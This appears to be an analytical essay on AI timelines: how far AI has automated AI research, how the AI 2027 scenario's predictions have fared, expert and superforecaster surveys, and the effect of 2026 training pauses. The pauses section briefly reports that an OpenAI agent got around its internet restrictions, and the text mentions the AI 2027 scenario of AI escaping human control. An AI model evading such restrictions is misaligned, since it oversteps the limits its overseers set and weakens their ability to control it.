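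Forethought also thinks people can partly choose the order in which AI capabilities arrive. It suggests investing early in better tools for forecasting and coordination, because they would be more useful before an intelligence explosion than after it.

### How far AI has automated AI research

Yudkowsky, Davidson and Forethought all give AI research a central role in how the period ends. Automating some of that research isn't enough to end the period, because new ideas also get harder to find. If the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, five generations take 73 months. If AI's help instead makes each generation take 10% less time than the one before, the five take 49 months, and if it halves the time, they take 23. In the last case, progress soon becomes so fast that something else, such as the supply of chips, has to limit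 it.

Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure calls for some caution.

Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace, which is roughly what one should expect. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time, and staff moved to the other 74%, research would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude would have to lead half the work to double the pace. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's finding, unless the two measure progress differently or the doubling was short-lived. Another rise like the one from February to August would make a large difference, because going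 from 26% to 80% would raise the calculated speedup from 1.35 times to 5 times.

OpenAI's agents have become much better at the research tasks its staff delegate, but people still choose most of those tasks, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Agents seem to be much better at carrying out research than at deciding what research is worth doing, so people could remain the slow part of the process for a while.

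The AI Futures Project has compared events with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and then escapes human control. According to the blog Second Thoughts, the project estimated that the speed-up in AI research was only 17% of the predicted level, while the leading companies' revenue was 80% of the predicted level.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that computing grew mostly at the predicted pace. The possible exception was the size of the largest training run. The project's best guess was that no leading company had done one substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it was very unsure because companies reveal so little.

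An outside count is more favorable to the scenario. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rates 27 of the 53 predictions it tracks as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only four as behind. Nine can't be tested yet. Some dangers have come early. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws about a year before the scenario predicted an AI would. This weakens the hope that dangerous abilities will appear only after AI has visibly sped up research.

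### Current forecasts

AI Futures expects the period to end soon. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and the project later found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen around May 2028. Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centers, which aren't good measures of what AI can do in practice. In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, which suggests they expected a short wait.

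The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), gets much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Without that condition, the expert forecast is later still, because it implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%).

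Part of the gap between the forecasts comes from their definitions. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including therapist, judge and diplomat. The AI Futures scenario depends first on AI that can do AI research, which a company could have while its models were still bad at therapy. Both forecasts concern what AI can do, and a transformed world would come later, so neither gives a date for the end of the pre-transformative period as defined here.

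Different definitions can't explain a 20-year gap unless automated AI research is surprisingly weak. If AI took over AI research in 2028 and made it several times faster, somebody would presumably build a good AI therapist long before 2050. Anyone who accepts both dates has to believe, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that the remaining skills depend on slow experience in the world. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect the expert date to move earlier, though AI has often been less capable at work than its high benchmark scores suggested.

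### How the 2026 pauses could lengthen the period

Most forecasts assume that companies keep training models as fast as they can, but in 2026 some companies paused part of their training. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning it used to prepare models for deployment, and had delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India.

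A pause causes little direct delay. Two weeks is just over 1% of Davidson's three years, and a company can make up some of the lost time because new chips keep arriving. If its computing power doubles every year, it will have about 12% more after a two-month pause than before it. If competitors keep going, the pause may affect who develops transformative AI first more than when it is developed. Forethought considers a coordinated slowdown worth preparing for on the silent path, and coordination would keep competitors from continuing if companies could verify that everyone had stopped.

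Pauses could have a larger effect by slowing the research that might end the period. A company that stops its best models from using tools also loses their help with experiments. Stricter monitoring could preserve some of this slowdown after training resumes, especially if people have to approve steps that agents used to take alone. The slowdown would lengthen the period most if AI were already doing much of the research.

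When a company holds back a finished model, its customers keep using older ones, and the economy continues to look normal for longer. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. If a company's own researchers can use the unreleased model, progress in the laboratory may hardly slow down, and the rest of the world will have less experience with such systems when the period ends.
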